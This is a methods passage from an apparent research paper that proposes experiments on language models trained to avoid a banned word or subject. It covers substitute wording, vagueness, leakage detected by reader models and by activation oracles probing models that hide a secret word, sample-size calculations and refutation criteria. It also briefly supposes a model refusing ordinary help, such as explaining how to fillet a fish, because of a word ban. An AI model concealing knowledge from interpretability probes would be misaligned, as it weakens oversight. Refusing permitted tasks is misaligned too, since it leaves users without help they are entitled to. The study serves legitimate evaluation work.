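The first measurement is how often the banned word appears. The concept library that Ramnauth and Scassellati built for their experiments is a useful model for the other measurements. It has 17 categories of concept and 986 entries, and it lists each concept's other names, descriptions and typical settings separately. In a similar library for knives, "blade" would be another name, "a sharp tool for slicing" a description and "a chopping board" part of a setting. A program could then distinguish probable substitutes for the banned word from phrases merely associated with it.

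People would need to check the program's labels. The categories would be the six outcomes from the kitchen example, plus one for vague answers in tasks that need the concept. A vague answer does part of the job without making clear what tool to use. Two people could independently label a few hundred texts without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The automatic judge that Zhang and colleagues used to identify refusals agreed almost perfectly with a second judge, but a refusal usually contains an obvious sentence such as "I can't help with that". Labellers will find it harder to agree on when a circumlocution becomes vague.

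How often a reader can recover the banned topic depends on the reader, so readers must be chosen carefully. When Candussio and colleagues had two models guess from the same Taboo descriptions, one had the target among its ten most likely guesses up to 24.7 per cent of the time, while the other never exceeded 10 per cent. At least two strong models from developers other than the tested model's should read each text, and people should read a smaller sample. Human readers are especially important because the tested model may settle on a synonym that only other models understand.

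The readers should not have learned from the banned models. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained models called activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's internal activity. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time in the models trained only to play the hinting game. Accuracy was 71 per cent for an oracle trained on a model that hid a different word, and 35 per cent for one trained on a model that hid the same word, although the word was still detectable inside that oracle. A reader trained on texts that describe knives without naming them might likewise learn not to mention knives.

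For tasks that need the concept, readers would see the answer without the question and try to name the missing tool. They could often guess "knife" just because the text is about a fish. To measure how much the setting gives away, researchers could delete every reference to the knife from answers the model gives without a ban, then show those to readers too. If readers named the tool in 40 per cent of the edited answers and 90 per cent of the answers written under a list ban, the replacement wording would account for the 50-point difference.

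A forced-choice test is more sensitive for tasks that do not need the concept. A model with a ban on knives and another with a ban on whales would write about the same kitchen, and the reader would pick the text by the model that had to avoid knives. A score far below 50 per cent would also reveal the ban, as in the experiments of Holtzman and West.

The spread of the ban requires words of several kinds. If the banned word is "whale", "whaling" shares its stem, "dolphin" has a related meaning, "wail" sounds similar and "wharf" begins with the same letters. For each word $w$, researchers could take ordinary sentences in which it appears and compare its probability under the ban with its probability under an unrelated one:

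$$s(w) = \ln p_{\text{whale ban}}(w) - \ln p_{\text{knife ban}}(w)$$

If "dolphin" has a probability of 0.10 under the ban on knives and 0.05 under the ban on whales, then $s = \ln(0.05/0.10) \approx -0.69$. If "wail" falls only from 0.10 to 0.098, then $s \approx -0.02$. Each group should contain at least 20 words that are about equally common. This comparison resembles *Diff Mining*, but it tests words chosen in advance and looks for decreases as well as increases. Repeating it with sentences that follow the training patterns and sentences that don't would show whether the ban depends on phrasing.

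Finally, the models should answer questions about subjects progressively less related to the banned one, such as scissors, surgery and astronomy, and take standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Subtracting the drop in scores under the unrelated ban would separate damage to related subjects from the damage training does in general.

### How many texts the test needs

A forced-choice test has to distinguish a small leak from luck. Suppose readers would be right 55 per cent of the time in the long run, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The standard formula for the number of independent trials gives

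$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.50 \cdot 0.50} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \cdot 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

In the numerator, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The two square roots measure how much individual answers vary when the true accuracy is 50 per cent and 55 per cent. The denominator is the difference to be detected, and halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials.

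| True accuracy | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

With 780 trials, a result would count as different from chance only if readers scored at least 53.5 per cent or at most 46.5 per cent. A score of exactly 50 per cent would make an average accuracy above about 53.5 per cent unlikely, but it would not prove that nothing leaked.

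The trials must be independent. In Holtzman and West's design, each story appeared in 56 of the 420 trials, so one unusually revealing story could raise the score in all 56. The proposed experiment would need 780 pairs with no text reused, or 1,560 texts. Showing each pair in both orders is still worthwhile, but the two answers should count as one trial.

These pairs could come from all ten concepts, 78 from each. That would be enough to detect an average leak of 5 points across the ten bans, but not to identify which bans leaked. A claim about banned concepts in general would rest on a sample of only ten concepts, however many texts the models wrote.

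Comparing two versions of the model takes more texts than comparing one version with chance. If readers recover the concept from 50 per cent of texts under one ban and 60 per cent under another, researchers need about 390 texts from each version to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Testing five predictions also gives luck more opportunities. If all the true differences were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level would be

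$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

Running each test at the 1 per cent significance level keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5 per cent. The forced-choice test would then need about 1,165 pairs.

### Results that would refute the predictions

Researchers should set the criteria before training any models. Otherwise they might be tempted to call any common synonym a fixed substitute and any weak answer vague. The table's cut-off of one half is somewhat arbitrary, but it would stop a mixture of many replacements from counting as a success.

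| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A list ban produces a fixed substitute | In tasks that need the concept, no single replacement makes up half of the references to it |
| A subject ban produces vagueness | Readers recover the concept as often as they do under the list ban |
| A subject ban damages neighbouring subjects | Neighbouring subjects lose no more accuracy than distant ones, after subtracting the losses under the unrelated ban |
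| An approved word reduces circumlocution | Circumlocutions are as common with the approved word as without it |
| Drift requires an updated ban | The main replacement changes as often with the original list as with the updated one, or does not change even when the list does |
| The ban spreads by stem and meaning | Words that only sound similar lose as much probability as related words, or related words lose no more than unrelated ones |

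Finding no significant difference would refute a prediction only if the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that mattered. When testing the approved word, for example, researchers might decide in advance that a reduction in circumlocutions of less than 10 percentage points is too small to matter. They could then reject the prediction if the results ruled out a reduction of 10 points or more.

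It would count against the human comparison more broadly if the list ban made the model refuse to explain how to fillet a fish, even though "blade" was available and would have earned a higher score. The model would be treating a ban on a word as a ban on the subject, which speakers of taboo languages seldom did when they had an acceptable replacement. If the subject ban led to a fixed substitute that people understood but the judge did not, the problem would be the judge. Researchers would then have to retrain it to recognise the substitute and rerun the subject ban before drawing any conclusion about vagueness.
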